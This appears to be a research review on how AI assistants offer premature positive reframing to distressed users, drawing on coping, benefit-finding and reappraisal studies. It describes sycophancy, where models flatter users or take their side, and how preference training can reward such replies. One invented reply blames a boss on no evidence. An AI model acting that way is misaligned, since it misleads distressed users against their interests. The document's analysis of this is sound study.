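# Premature Positive Reframing by Language Models and Its Effects on Users' Coping

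## Coping, positive reframing and assistants that give comfort

Positive reframing means offering someone else a more favourable reading of their situation, as when a friend calls a lost job a fresh start or a coach calls a defeat a lesson. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which are chatbots built on large language models, do this too. Most people use them to look things up or get work done, but a fair number also go to them when they are upset. Reframing is premature when, for instance, it comes before the assistant has acknowledged that the person is hurt. Psychologists who study coping have found that brighter readings of a misfortune sometimes help, sometimes do nothing and sometimes make things worse, so it matters how readily assistants offer them. Assistants can also make the opposite mistake of agreeing with whatever a distressed person says.

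In an invented example, a user sends an assistant only this message: "I didn't get the promotion. I've been working towards it for two years and I feel like a fool." It contains no reason for the refusal, no mention of a boss and no request.

### Appraisal and coping

The standard account of why such news hurts comes from the 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. They held that how bad a person feels after an event depends partly on their appraisal, which is their interpretation of what the event means for them. This is why two colleagues who miss the same promotion can feel very differently about it.

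Appraisal has two parts, which *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) calls primary and secondary. Primary appraisal is the judgement of what is at stake. For the invented user, that could be salary or standing in the office, though the word "fool" suggests it is more likely self-respect. Secondary appraisal is the judgement of what one can do about it. The user could ask for the reasons, apply again or look for another employer, or there may be nothing they can do. According to *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs*, a 2026 paper that revisits the theory, stress arises when a person judges that a situation is relevant to their well-being and demands more than they have to meet it with. The 1986 study followed the same adults through different stressful encounters and found that how they coped was strongly related to how they appraised the encounter.

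"Coping" has a broader meaning in this literature than in everyday speech. Folkman and Moskowitz (2004), in *Coping*, define it as whatever people think and do to manage the internal and external demands of a situation they find stressful. The definition covers these efforts whether or not they succeed, so someone who drinks for a week after bad news is still coping, though poorly.

Researchers usually sort coping by its target. In problem-focused coping, the person tries to change the situation, so the invented user might ask the panel for feedback or contest the decision. In emotion-focused coping, the person works on the distress. Lau and Tov (2023), in *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, give exercise and watching television as examples. In meaning-focused coping, the person looks for sense or value in what happened. The user might come to think that learning to run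 a team made the two years worth it.

*Stress and coping in the face of COVID-19*, a study of health workers in Burkina Faso, Senegal and The Gambia, describes meaning-focused coping as finding sense in overwhelming and uncontrollable situations where other strategies have already failed. On that description, it tends to come late, but an assistant that opens with the silver lining offers it before anyone knows whether the situation can still be changed. Some researchers define the term more broadly (Lau and Tov apply it to ordinary daily annoyances), so this is a reason to be suspicious of early reframing but is not yet enough to make a case against it.

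Reappraisal means changing how one interprets an event in order to change how one feels, and positive reappraisal makes the interpretation more favourable. Lau and Tov class positive reappraisal as meaning-focused coping, though older classifications put it under emotion-focused coping. They cite earlier work by Folkman in which people who found positive meaning in an experience typically felt more positive emotion whether or not their negative emotion decreased. Our user could feel proud of the two years and still feel humiliated by how they ended, so a more cheerful second message would not show that the humiliation had gone.

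In positive reappraisal, a person finds a positive meaning in their own experience, whereas in positive reframing, another person or an assistant suggests it. For example, a user might conclude after a fortnight that a difficult two years taught them something, or an assistant might tell them so in the first line of its reply. Most of the classic coping research concerns the person's own thinking, so applying its results to interpretations that come from outside requires further argument or, preferably, evidence.

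### The usual forms of a positive reframe

*Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (Ziems, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines positive reframing as rewriting a negative text from a more positive point of view without contradicting its original meaning, and sets language models this task. In its example, a complaint about a bland dish, changing "bland" to "tasty" doesn't count because it reverses the meaning. An acceptable reframing is "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one", which still implies that the dish was poor but shifts attention to the cook's abilities.

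They list six forms, drawn from positive psychology. The example lines below are invented, and apply each form to the missed promotion.

| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Treats the setback as a chance to improve | "Now you know what to work on before you apply again." |
| Impermanence | Points out that bad things pass, or that others have been through them | "It stings now, but it will fade. Nearly everyone gets turned down at some point." |
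| Optimism | Shifts the weight to the good sides of the situation | "You still have a job you're good at." |
| Thankfulness | Expresses gratitude for something in it | "Be glad you had two years with people who taught you so much." |
| Self-affirmation | Names the person's strengths or values | "Working at one thing for two years takes persistence." |
| Neutralising | Swaps a harsh word for a milder one | "You misjudged your chances," in place of "I was a fool." |

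Ziems and colleagues built a training set by asking crowd workers to rewrite tweets carrying the hashtag #stressed, using whichever forms of positive reframing they liked. Of the 8,349 rewrites, 48.7% used optimism, 36.1% neutralising, 25.4% growth, 19.5% impermanence, 13.0% thankfulness and 10.1% self-affirmation (a rewrite could combine several). These figures give a rough picture of how people respond when asked to put a stranger's complaint in a more positive light. A sample of the rewrites scored about 4 out of 5 on average for how genuine they sounded, but the ratings came from other annotators, not from the stressed people who had posted the tweets.

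*Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating, and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) still uses this scheme. Its instructions to newer models use five of the six forms, with thankfulness included under optimism.

Ziems and colleagues required reframes to stay true to the source, partly because of research suggesting that faked positivity may do more harm than good. But a reframe can be consistent with everything a person has written and still be wrong about their life. For example, "Now you know what to work on" doesn't contradict the invented user's message, but it may be false, because perhaps nobody gave the user any feedback.

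Reframes also differ in how positive they are. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) gives the example of a programmer who has done badly at a hackathon, a short programming contest. "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" is overly positive and likely to lead to disappointment, while "I may or may not succeed, but I'll keep trying" allows for both outcomes. The paper treats empathy and positivity as separate qualities, so a reframe can be high in one and low in the other.

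### Four replies to one message

Here are four things an assistant might write back to the user who missed the promotion. All four are invented.

The cheerful reply is, "This could turn out to be the best thing for your career! Those two years gave you skills nobody can take away, and now you know exactly what to aim for in the next round."

The asking reply reads, "Two years is a long time to work towards something and then hear no. It makes sense that you feel foolish right now, even if you did nothing foolish. What did they tell you about the decision?"

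The reply that sides with the user reads, "Your boss is to blame for this. You gave him two years and he passed you over because he doesn't value you, and that is never going to change."

The tentative reply was, "That sounds painful, and after two years I can see why it feels so personal. I don't know how they decided, so tell me if this doesn't fit: sometimes a no comes down to budget or timing more than to the person. Does that seem possible, or is it too soon to think about?"

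*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) scores emotional support from language models by distinguishing soothing (comfort, including acknowledging feelings), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what caused it or who was in the wrong). The replies differ in how much they soothe and reframe. The bright reply reframes and hardly soothes, the asking reply mostly soothes, and the tentative reply soothes first and then reframes, leaving the user free to reject the new view if it doesn't help.

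Chi and colleagues define reframing more broadly than positive reframing. Their definition includes general psychological explanation and gentle pushback on the user's moral judgements, neither of which has to be positive. A high score for reframing on their scale therefore doesn't necessarily indicate positive reframing.

The siding reply is an extreme case of endorsement, since the user never mentioned a boss. It contains two faults that Chi and colleagues score separately. One is moral agreement, which means saying that somebody did wrong. The other is treating a guess about motives or the future as fact, as in "he doesn't value you" and "that is never going to change". An assistant that replied "yes, you should have seen this coming" would also be endorsing, with the user as the one to blame.

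Endorsement is easy to confuse with validation, which means conveying that a feeling is understandable without judging whether the person has read events correctly. In the asking reply, the assistant validates the user by acknowledging that feeling foolish makes sense, without agreeing that the user is a fool. Chi and colleagues scored 8,930 model replies and found almost no correlation (.04) between soothing and endorsement, so a warm tone is a poor guide to whether a reply also takes the user's side.

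Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated badly. If the company had promised the user the post in writing and then given it to the director's nephew, for example, "that was unfair" would be a decent thing to say. But an assistant that takes the user's side after one short message is guessing about what happened. The reply that offers a positive reframing also relies on guesses, which are easier to miss because they are pleasant.

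### How many people bring their troubles to an assistant

The safest estimate of how many adults in the United States use chatbots for emotional support or advice is probably the one in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, using a panel that represents the whole adult population. One in ten said they used chatbots this way, or roughly 26 million people. About half of adults do not use chatbots at all, so the share among chatbot users is closer to one in five. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, the figure is 20%, compared with 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

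Other surveys give higher numbers. Stade, Tait and colleagues (2026), in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, found that 24% of their adult participants used language models for mental health. They thought their sample probably overrepresented technology enthusiasts, so they made a conservative correction and estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults, or roughly 5 or 6 per cent, use them this way. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects estimates for adults of up to 47%, the highest from a sample of 393 people. Some of this spread must come from differences in the questions, since a person may get comfort from a chatbot without thinking of it as "mental health". Figures from outside the United States are even less certain. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, repeats estimates of about 37%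 of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% in an Australian community sample, but says that robust data do not yet exist.

Seeking emotional support from chatbots is common among young people and seems to be growing. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2%, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people nationwide, had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The team's survey a year earlier, which worded the question slightly differently, found 13.1%. Of those who had sought such advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, so they would often have had no second opinion on a poor answer.

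Of those who received advice, 25.0% called it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports on 157 people who used general-purpose AI for support. All were former users of one well-being app, so they are hardly typical. Most (77%) wanted advice or problem-solving, and 55% wanted to vent or feel heard, but 37% used AI for coping tools such as grounding exercises or cognitive reframing. Some users, then, do want a new way of looking at things, and an assistant that never offered one would let them down.

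### How preference training works

Preference training tunes a model towards replies that people, or a model of people's judgments, score highly. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, which leaves it able to continue a conversation in many styles. Developers then have it write two or more replies to the same message, and raters choose the one they prefer. The raters may be paid staff, ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, or another AI model working from written guidelines. In the classic method, developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant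 over many rounds to write replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Either way, the assistant gets better at producing what raters choose, and raters normally choose immediately after reading a reply once. They do not find out whether the user slept that night or asked for feedback the following week. If raters even slightly prefer bright replies, or replies that side with the user, training can make the assistant give them habitually.

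Whether raters do lean that way is an empirical question. Related questions are how often assistants send something like the bright reply to people they know almost nothing about, why they do it, and whether preference training is to blame. Another is how the reply affects the person who missed the promotion, both in the first few minutes and a month later, when they think about it again.

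## Benefit-finding: when people see good in their own misfortune

Suppose the user who missed the promotion remarks half a year later, unprompted, that the refusal turned out well because they now get home in time for dinner. Psychologists call this benefit-finding, a person's own report that something good has come of an adversity. People also do it after far worse events. Sears, Stanton and Danoff-Burg (2003), in *The yellow brick road and the emerald city*, found that 83% of women with early breast cancer named at least one good thing that had come of it. Frazier and Kaler (2006) write in *Assessing the Validity of Self-Reported Stress-Related Growth* that the changes people report most often include a greater appreciation of life, better relationships, new priorities, stronger faith and a sense of being a stronger person.

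People who see some good in a misfortune may cope better, but it is not obvious that benefit-finding causes the better coping, or that somebody else can prompt it. Both would have to be true for an assistant to help in this way by pointing out the good early.

### How it differs from reappraisal and growth

Benefit-finding is a belief that someone can hold without using it for anything, whereas positive reappraisal is an effort to cope. *Construing benefits from adversity*, a 1996 review by Affleck and Tennen, makes a similar distinction between benefit-finding and benefit-reminding, which is deliberately using the belief to cope. The review illustrates this with day-by-day research on people in chronic pain. A man might believe that years of back pain have made him more patient, but he is making a coping effort only when he deliberately thinks about that to get through a bad afternoon.

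Posttraumatic growth is a bigger claim than benefit-finding. *Posttraumatic Growth and Adjustment among Individuals with Cancer or HIV/AIDS* (Sawyer, Ayers and Field, 2010) uses the term for a positive change from a person's previous level of functioning that results from struggling with very hard circumstances. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) distinguishes growth from recovery with the example of a father who withdraws from his partner and friends after his only child dies of leukaemia. If he later rebuilds those relationships to what they were, he has recovered, but he has grown only if they end up better than before. By this definition, people can sincerely believe they have grown and be wrong. It is much harder to be wrong about having found a benefit, because that only requires believing there is one.

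Researchers often blur the distinction between benefit-finding and posttraumatic growth. *Benefit finding in response to general life stress* (Cassidy, McLaughlin and Giles, 2014) defines benefit-finding as a process of deriving growth from adversity, and *Benefit finding and well-being over the course of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore, Rubin and Heaney, 2023) measured it with a questionnaire designed for posttraumatic growth. Much of the evidence on benefit-finding is therefore also evidence on reported growth, and the two are hard to separate.

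Sears and colleagues followed 60 women with early breast cancer and measured positive reappraisal and benefit-finding separately. Positive reappraisal predicted the women's later mood, while benefit-finding predicted none of the outcomes. This fits the idea that the coping effort helps and that believing in a benefit does little by itself. But the sample was small, and more than four in five women reported a benefit, which left few to compare them with, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak effect.

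### Less depression, more intrusive thoughts

*A meta-analytic review of benefit finding and growth* (Helgeson, Reynolds and Tomich, 2006) pooled 87 cross-sectional studies, which measure benefit-finding and well-being at the same time. The events studied included chronic illness, sexual assault and natural disaster. People who reported more benefits were less depressed and had more positive well-being, but they also had more intrusive and avoidant thoughts about what had happened. Intrusive thoughts come unbidden, and avoidant ones involve trying to keep the subject out of mind. Clinicians generally treat both as symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Sawyer and colleagues summarise the results as showing no link between benefit-finding and anxiety, general distress, quality of life or how healthy people felt.

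This pattern is odd if benefit-finding is simply good for people. One explanation is that intrusive thoughts are part of processing the event. Helgeson and colleagues found that the link between these thoughts and benefit-finding weakened with time after the event, and Cassidy and colleagues suggest that people who went through the event recently are still processing it, perhaps on the way to a good outcome. The British Psychological Society's *What doesn't kill us* goes further and presents a theory that post-traumatic stress triggers growth.

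A less hopeful explanation is that people who hurt more have more reason to look for something good. Frazier and Kaler raise this possibility when they discuss whether reports of growth are partly illusions that people form to relieve their distress. Distress comes first in both explanations, but they differ on whether finding a benefit then has any effect.

Some evidence suggests that distress comes before benefit-finding. In *Who benefits?*, Tartaro, Roberts and colleagues questioned more than 700 women at a breast clinic before any of them had a diagnosis. Thirty-nine of those who turned out to have cancer completed all four assessments over the next two and a half years. The women who found benefits in the illness had already been highly distressed before the diagnosis, compared with those who found none. The sample is very small, but few other studies measured people before they received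 bad news.

In *A meta-analytic clarification of the relationship between posttraumatic growth and symptoms*, Shakespeare-Finch and Lurie (2014) found a nontrivial correlation of .315 between reported growth and post-traumatic symptoms, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. A curve fitted somewhat better than a straight line (.372), which means the same rise in symptoms does not go with the same rise in reported growth at every level. A person who talks about how much they have learned from a disaster may well still have nightmares about it, and an assistant that took such talk as a sign of recovery would sometimes be badly mistaken.

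Following people over time complicates this further. Moore and colleagues surveyed 701 adults, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, at one, three, six and twelve months after the first pandemic lockdown order. At every point the more distressed people reported more benefits. Yet between the sixth and twelfth months average distress fell from 4.26 to 3.43 on a scale of 0 to 10, while the average benefit score rose slightly, from 2.51 to 2.68 on a scale of 1 to 6. Comparing people with each other suggests that distress and benefits go together, whereas watching the whole group over those six months suggests the reverse. Both can be true, because the people who suffer most may look hardest for benefits while everybody finds them easier to see once things improve. (The adversity was also fairly mild for many of them. Fewer than 1% had a case of COVID-19 in the household during the year.)

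In *Longitudinal trajectories of benefit finding and its associations with emotion regulation*, a 2026 study of Chinese college students, steeper rises in benefit-finding were strongly associated with steeper falls in depressive symptoms (standardised coefficient −.656). Both changes happened over the same period, so we can't tell which drove the other. *A Longitudinal Study of Post-Traumatic Growth and Psychological Distress*, on survivors of colorectal cancer, comes closer to showing which came first. When a survivor's distress rose from one year to the next, their later gains in benefit-finding were smaller. Feeling better may help people see some good in what happened, in which case benefit-finding is at least partly a result of recovery.

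### Two breast cancer studies that seem to disagree

In 2004 the journal *Health Psychology* published two studies of women with breast cancer that point in opposite directions.

Tomich and Helgeson, in *Is Finding Something Good in the Bad Always Good?*, followed 364 women with stage I to III breast cancer. The women answered questions four, seven and thirteen months after diagnosis. In one item, which Cassidy and colleagues quote, they rated whether having had breast cancer "has helped me become a stronger person". At the first assessment, women who found more benefits felt more negative emotion. Over the next nine months, benefit-finding was associated with worse quality of life, but only among women with more severe disease. Those women had also reported more benefits at the first assessment, as had women with lower socioeconomic status and women from ethnic minorities.

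For *Finding Benefit in Breast Cancer During the Year After Diagnosis*, Carver and Antoni (2004) studied 230 women with early-stage breast cancer and followed up four to seven years later. According to *Resilience in Cancer Patients* (Seiler and Jenewein, 2019), women who had found more benefit in the first year were less distressed and depressed at follow-up, even after Carver and Antoni controlled for their initial distress and depression.

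Both teams first measured benefit-finding within a year of diagnosis, so the difference between their results can't simply be that early benefit-finding does harm and late benefit-finding does good. Carver and Antoni's result is evidence against a blanket rule that seeing the good early is bad for people.

Disease severity explains more of the difference between the two studies. Tomich and Helgeson linked benefit-finding to bad outcomes only among women with more severe disease, and Carver and Antoni's sample had only early-stage disease. Most of the women who fared badly in the first study would probably not have been in the second, in which case the results hardly conflict. One guess about why severity matters is that a woman who decides at four months that cancer has set her life in order may struggle to keep believing it if treatment fails, and may have put off grieving or planning in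 the meantime. But it is also possible that women with severe disease who were already getting worse were more likely to look for benefits, which would produce the same figures even if benefit-finding did no harm.

The length of follow-up may matter too. Tomich and Helgeson's last assessment came about thirteen months after diagnosis. In a study of 280 bereaved people that Seiler and Jenewein describe, Davis and colleagues found that making sense of the death was associated with less distress only in the first year, whereas finding a benefit was most strongly associated with adjustment at 13 and 18 months. If illness works like bereavement, Tomich and Helgeson stopped measuring at about the time when the associations with better adjustment begin. But Wood, Foran and Britt's survey of soldiers four and nine months after they returned from Iraq, *Limitations of benefit finding as a coping mechanism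 for combat-related PTSD symptoms*, suggests that benefit-finding may protect against post-traumatic symptoms for only a limited time, so we can't assume that its advantages generally grow over the years.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Carver and Antoni looked at distress and depression. Quality of life is broader and usually includes physical functioning, which advanced cancer and its treatment can damage however a woman thinks about her illness.

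The relationship between benefit-finding and adjustment may also be curved. Lechner, Carver and colleagues (2006), in *Curvilinear associations between benefit finding and psychosocial adjustment to breast cancer*, found that women who reported few benefits and women who reported many were both better adjusted than those in between. Someone who finds no benefit may not have experienced the illness as a crisis. Two teams can get opposite slopes from this same pattern if one sample reports mostly low to moderate benefits and the other mostly moderate to high.

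Of these explanations, severity has the most direct support, since Tomich and Helgeson found the difference within their own sample. None of them shows that benefit-finding caused the good outcome in Carver and Antoni's study. The study allowed for initial distress, but optimism or a supportive family could still have made a woman both quicker to see benefits and less depressed years later. The same doubt applies to an older and more striking result that Cassidy and colleagues report. Among 287 men who had recently had a first heart attack, those who saw benefits in it were less likely to have another over the next eight years, even after accounting for age, socioeconomic status and the severity of the disease. Linley and Joseph (2004) reviewed 39 studies of positive change after trauma and found that people who went on reporting growth over time were less distressed later, so a benefit that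 someone still believes in years afterwards may matter more than one they mention once soon after the event.

### Whether people have really changed

A survivor who says "I'm closer to my family now" has to judge how close they are today, recall how close they were before, work out the difference and decide how much of it the illness caused. People are poor at judging how they have changed, even without a trauma. Frazier and Kaler cite a study in which students' judgements of how much their personality had changed over four years at college correlated only .22 with the change measured by standard tests. There is also evidence that people create a sense of progress by belittling their former selves.

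In the first of three tests of reported growth, Frazier and Kaler took a national survey of 7,189 American adults, found 70 people who had had breast cancer, and matched each with someone of the same sex, age, marital status, ethnicity and education. Respondents didn't think the survey was about coping with cancer, so they had no special reason to sound brave. The survivors scored no higher than their matches on life satisfaction, relationships, concern for others or self-image, though they should have if cancer commonly makes people grow. They did attach more importance to spirituality, by about half a standard deviation. When Frazier and Kaler repeated the comparison with people who had had heart attacks or multiple sclerosis, the few differences they found favoured the healthy group.

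This test is weak because its average includes survivors who never claimed to have grown. For the second study, Frazier and Kaler therefore paired 34 students who said that something positive had come of their worst experience with 34 who had been through the same kind of event and said nothing had. Six to eight weeks later, the first group scored somewhat higher on gratitude, relationships and self-acceptance. The differences were small to medium and none was statistically significant, but a sample of 68 is too small for that to prove much. The behavioural results are harder to dismiss. About the same share of each group was willing to volunteer with people who had suffered similar events (38% and 35%), but only 9% of those who saw something positive had done so, against 18% of the others. The group that saw something positive also scored slightly lower on empathy.

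In the third study, 96 students filled in a scale of perceived benefits and, weeks later, ordinary measures of the same areas of life. Someone who reports becoming closer to their family should score well on family relationships in particular. But after Frazier and Kaler controlled for general good mood, reports of family closeness correlated .17 with the quality of family relationships and .41 with self-esteem. Averaged over all five areas, correlations with the matching measure (.29) were not significantly higher than those with the other measures (.16). Perhaps people who name specific changes are partly expressing a general satisfaction with how they have come through.

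A before-and-after comparison is a better test than any of these, but it requires measurements from before the event. Mangelsdorf and colleagues collected 122 longitudinal studies covering 98,436 people. They counted growth as genuine only if repeated measurements showed a rise, and left out studies that relied on people's own estimates of how they had changed. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of being in control of one's life tended to improve after major events, whether happy or unhappy. In most of the studies with a control group, though, the people who had gone through the event did no better than those who hadn't. Meaning in life and spirituality showed no growth. Some of the improvement may therefore have happened anyway as people got older, rather than because of the misfortune.

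Perceived change matches measured change poorly when researchers compare the two in the same people. Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Frazier and others in which the two agreed only for spirituality, and people generally overestimated how much they had developed. Frazier and Kaler cite a study of cancer patients from before to after treatment, in which the correlation between perceived and measured change was .15. Jayawickreme, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, points out that the main theories define posttraumatic growth as a change in personality, but most people who study it have made little use of what personality researchers know about measuring such change.

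Some people may still grow through hardship, since average scores can stay level while some people's scores rise and others' fall. Mangelsdorf and colleagues want more controlled studies before anyone settles the question. Even an illusory benefit may be useful. Frazier and Kaler mention research in which believing that one has social support did more good than actually receiving it, and believing that one has grown could work in a similar way. But the evidence above does make it a poor idea for an assistant to tell users as fact that hardship will make them stronger.

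### Asking people to find benefits

The studies discussed so far observed people who did or didn't find benefits. To test whether people can be prompted to find benefits, and whether doing so helps them, researchers have to randomly assign some people to try it and compare them with a control group. Participants usually write for fifteen or twenty minutes on several occasions about the good that has come of a bad experience, while the control group writes about something neutral, such as how they organise their time.

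*Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 trials of positive writing in people without a clinical condition. Five were about benefit-finding.

| Who wrote | About what | Better than neutral writing | No better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 students, United States | A traumatic experience | Fewer health centre visits up to five months later | Mood straight after writing |
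| 79 students, Australia | An upsetting experience | Reported growth at two months | Depression, anxiety, stress |
| 33 carers of children with autism, United Kingdom | Caring | Fewer people with clinical levels of anxiety at three months | Depression, stress |
| 88 carers, Ireland | Caring | Nothing | Benefit-finding, quality of life, depression, anxiety |
| 91 adults, United Kingdom | The COVID-19 pandemic | Anxiety straight after writing | Depression, general anxiety, stress and physical symptoms at two weeks |

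The first three trials each had one encouraging result, but the result was different in each. A few differences will turn up by chance when several small trials each measure several outcomes, so this is weak support for the exercise. The Irish trial gives the most reason to doubt that benefit-finding can be instilled, because the carers who wrote about the benefits of caring did not report more benefits afterwards than the control group did. By contrast, the students in the Australian trial did report more growth, but they were no less depressed, anxious or stressed. This is roughly what one would expect if the exercise changed how they described the event but not how they felt about it.

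In the pandemic trial, anxiety dropped more in the benefit-finding group than in the other group immediately after each session, but two weeks later both groups had improved by similar amounts. Anyone who judged the exercise by how people felt right after writing would have thought it worked. Raters who choose between an assistant's replies similarly judge them before any later effects can be seen.

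The method may still work. Hoult and colleagues rated four of the five trials as poor in quality and the other as fair, and two of the five lost more than 40% of their participants. A trial with 33 carers is too small to rule out a modest effect. The reviewers also note that other kinds of positive writing, such as gratitude letters, may look more successful partly because researchers tested them on happiness and life satisfaction, which are easier to raise than depression and anxiety are to lower. Healthy volunteers also had less room to improve than people in real difficulty.

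*Randomized Controlled Trial of SecondStory, an Intervention Targeting Posttraumatic Growth* compared SecondStory, a programme that aims directly at growth, with expressive writing in bereaved adults. In expressive writing, people put their thoughts and feelings about a painful event into words. Reported growth rose and post-traumatic stress fell in both groups. So people in mourning may come to report growth without a programme that steers them towards it, though time alone could also account for some of the change.

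### Genuine and forced benefits

"Genuine" has two meanings here. Mangelsdorf and colleagues call growth genuine if measurements before and after the event show it. In the second sense, a benefit is genuine, rather than forced, if the person arrived at it themselves, believes it, and could have said there was none without disappointing anybody. The user who gets home for dinner may have found a benefit that is genuine in this second sense, even if they actually get home no earlier than before. Someone who says "it was all for the best" because a friend is waiting to hear it has not found one, even if their life has improved.

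The reasons for taking the second distinction seriously come mostly from clinicians and indirect evidence. Frazier and Kaler list several pressures that could make people report benefits they don't feel. People want to look as though they are coping, friends may react badly to continued distress, and in the United States there is something like a cultural script that people should grow from suffering. They cite a therapist who had some clients apologise to her for being unable to smile in the face of adversity. They also mention that people reported more growth after terrorist attacks in the United States than in Spain, which fits the idea of a script, though the attacks were very different.

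*Dispositional and stressor-related emotion regulation* (2012) describes a study in which women who coped by expressing their emotions about four months after a breast cancer diagnosis came to see more benefit in the experience over the next eighteen months. Women whose partners were emotionally expressive also saw more benefit. The study was observational, so women who express their feelings may differ from the others in other ways. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that expressing distress keeps people from seeing something good later, which is the worry behind a lot of hasty cheering up.

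None of these studies tested the effect of pressing people to see good in their misfortune. Questionnaires give the same score to people who believe they benefited and people who say so to be polite. In the writing trials, researchers applied mild pressure by telling participants to look for benefits, but participants chose the benefits themselves and could keep them private. An assistant that names the benefit for the user applies more pressure. An experiment could test the effect of such pressure by leaving some people free to decide whether any good had come of their misfortune, pressing others to say that it had, and comparing how upset the two groups were a few months later when they thought about the event.

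## Positive reappraisal: when a new reading helps and when it costs

Researchers have had little success in getting people to find benefits in a misfortune, but they can easily ask someone to look at an event differently and see how they feel a minute later. Psychologists now publish thousands of articles a year on reappraisal. On average, reappraisal makes people feel somewhat better. But many people who try it feel no better, and some who do may then neglect a problem they could have solved.

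### How reappraisal changes a feeling

Most of this research uses the psychologist James Gross's process model, which *Flexible Emotion Regulation* (Kobylińska and Kusev, 2019) summarises. In the model, an emotion develops over time and a person can intervene at five points. The user who missed the promotion could skip the party for the successful candidate (choosing situations), ask the panel to think again (changing the situation), watch a film to keep their mind off it (directing attention), interpret the refusal differently (changing its meaning) or hide their feelings from colleagues (controlling the response). Reappraisal is the fourth of these, and Gross expects it to work better than hiding feelings because it changes the emotion itself and not just its outward signs.

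Ortner, Ste Marie and Corno (2016), in *Cognitive Costs of Reappraisal*, explain the mental steps of reappraisal with the example of a driver overtaken by an ambulance. The driver first worries that somebody may be terribly hurt, then thinks that the town is close and the person will soon be in hospital. The two interpretations compete, and the worry fades if the calmer one wins. For the invented user, "I was a fool" comes first. Something like "they only had the budget for one post" has to occur to them and be believable enough to displace it. Distraction avoids this competition because the person stops thinking about the event.

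Kobylińska and Kusev describe the average effects of reappraisal in meta-analyses as small to medium. In *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, Haines, Gleeson and colleagues (2016) say it is only modestly effective at changing emotions and only modestly predicts how well people are doing. Two experiments described below found effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who reappraised has about a 58% chance of feeling better than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

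People who reappraise habitually also tend to have higher well-being. *Coping With Health Threats* (Smith, Willroth and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which reappraisal predicted less depression and anxiety among men with HIV, people in infertility treatment and people newly diagnosed with cancer. This may be partly because reappraisal comes more easily to people who are already coping well.

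### Many people try it and fail

Ford and Troy (2019), in *Reappraisal Reconsidered*, argue against concluding from such results that reappraisal is easy or that people should do it often. In laboratory studies that put participants in a bad mood, between a third and a half felt worse after trying to reappraise than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried to reappraise the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale.

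Trying to reappraise and failing may itself do some harm. Frequent attempts at reappraisal were associated with more depressive symptoms in people who were poor at it and fewer in people who were skilled. Ford and Troy caution that the data come from a single point in time and that the cause probably runs both ways, since depression also makes it harder to think of a better interpretation. Still, failure could plausibly do harm if a user who already feels like a fool takes their inability to cheer up as more proof of it.

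Some events also leave little to reinterpret. A parent whose child has died has much less to reinterpret than a user who missed a promotion, who can wonder about the budget, the timing or the panel's tastes.

### Strong emotion

Reappraisal also seems to be harder when the emotion is strong. Sheppes and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how this affects which strategy people choose. *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers teach participants several strategies, show them a preview of an upsetting picture and let them choose a strategy. Participants then use it while they see the picture for longer. They tend to choose reappraisal for mild pictures and distraction for intense ones. Kobylińska and Kusev add that people preferred distraction when the mental demands were high or when they had a short-term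 goal, and reappraisal when they had a long-term one.

Ortner and colleagues tested whether stronger emotion really makes reappraisal more effortful. They analysed 88 students who looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures while reappraising them, hiding their feelings or simply looking. One second after each picture appeared, the students heard a tone and pressed a button to show whether it was high or low. A slow answer suggested that their mind was busy. Reappraisal slowed them down more when an unpleasant picture was intense than when it was mild. The students who reappraised most in everyday life were slowed less, so practice may make it easier. (The instructions let students either reinterpret a picture or view it with detachment, so the result isn't specific to positive reappraisal.)

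Ortner and colleagues cite some experiments with sad films in which reappraisal reduced people's sadness if they began it early in the film, but not if they began late. Those who began early did so before the sadness had built up. Someone who writes to an assistant that they feel like a fool may already have been upset for hours, so these results don't necessarily support reframing as soon as possible.

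Ford and Troy also describe a study of firefighters. Those who tried reappraisal more during intense laboratory stressors than during mild ones were most at risk of post-traumatic symptoms when they faced traumatic events.

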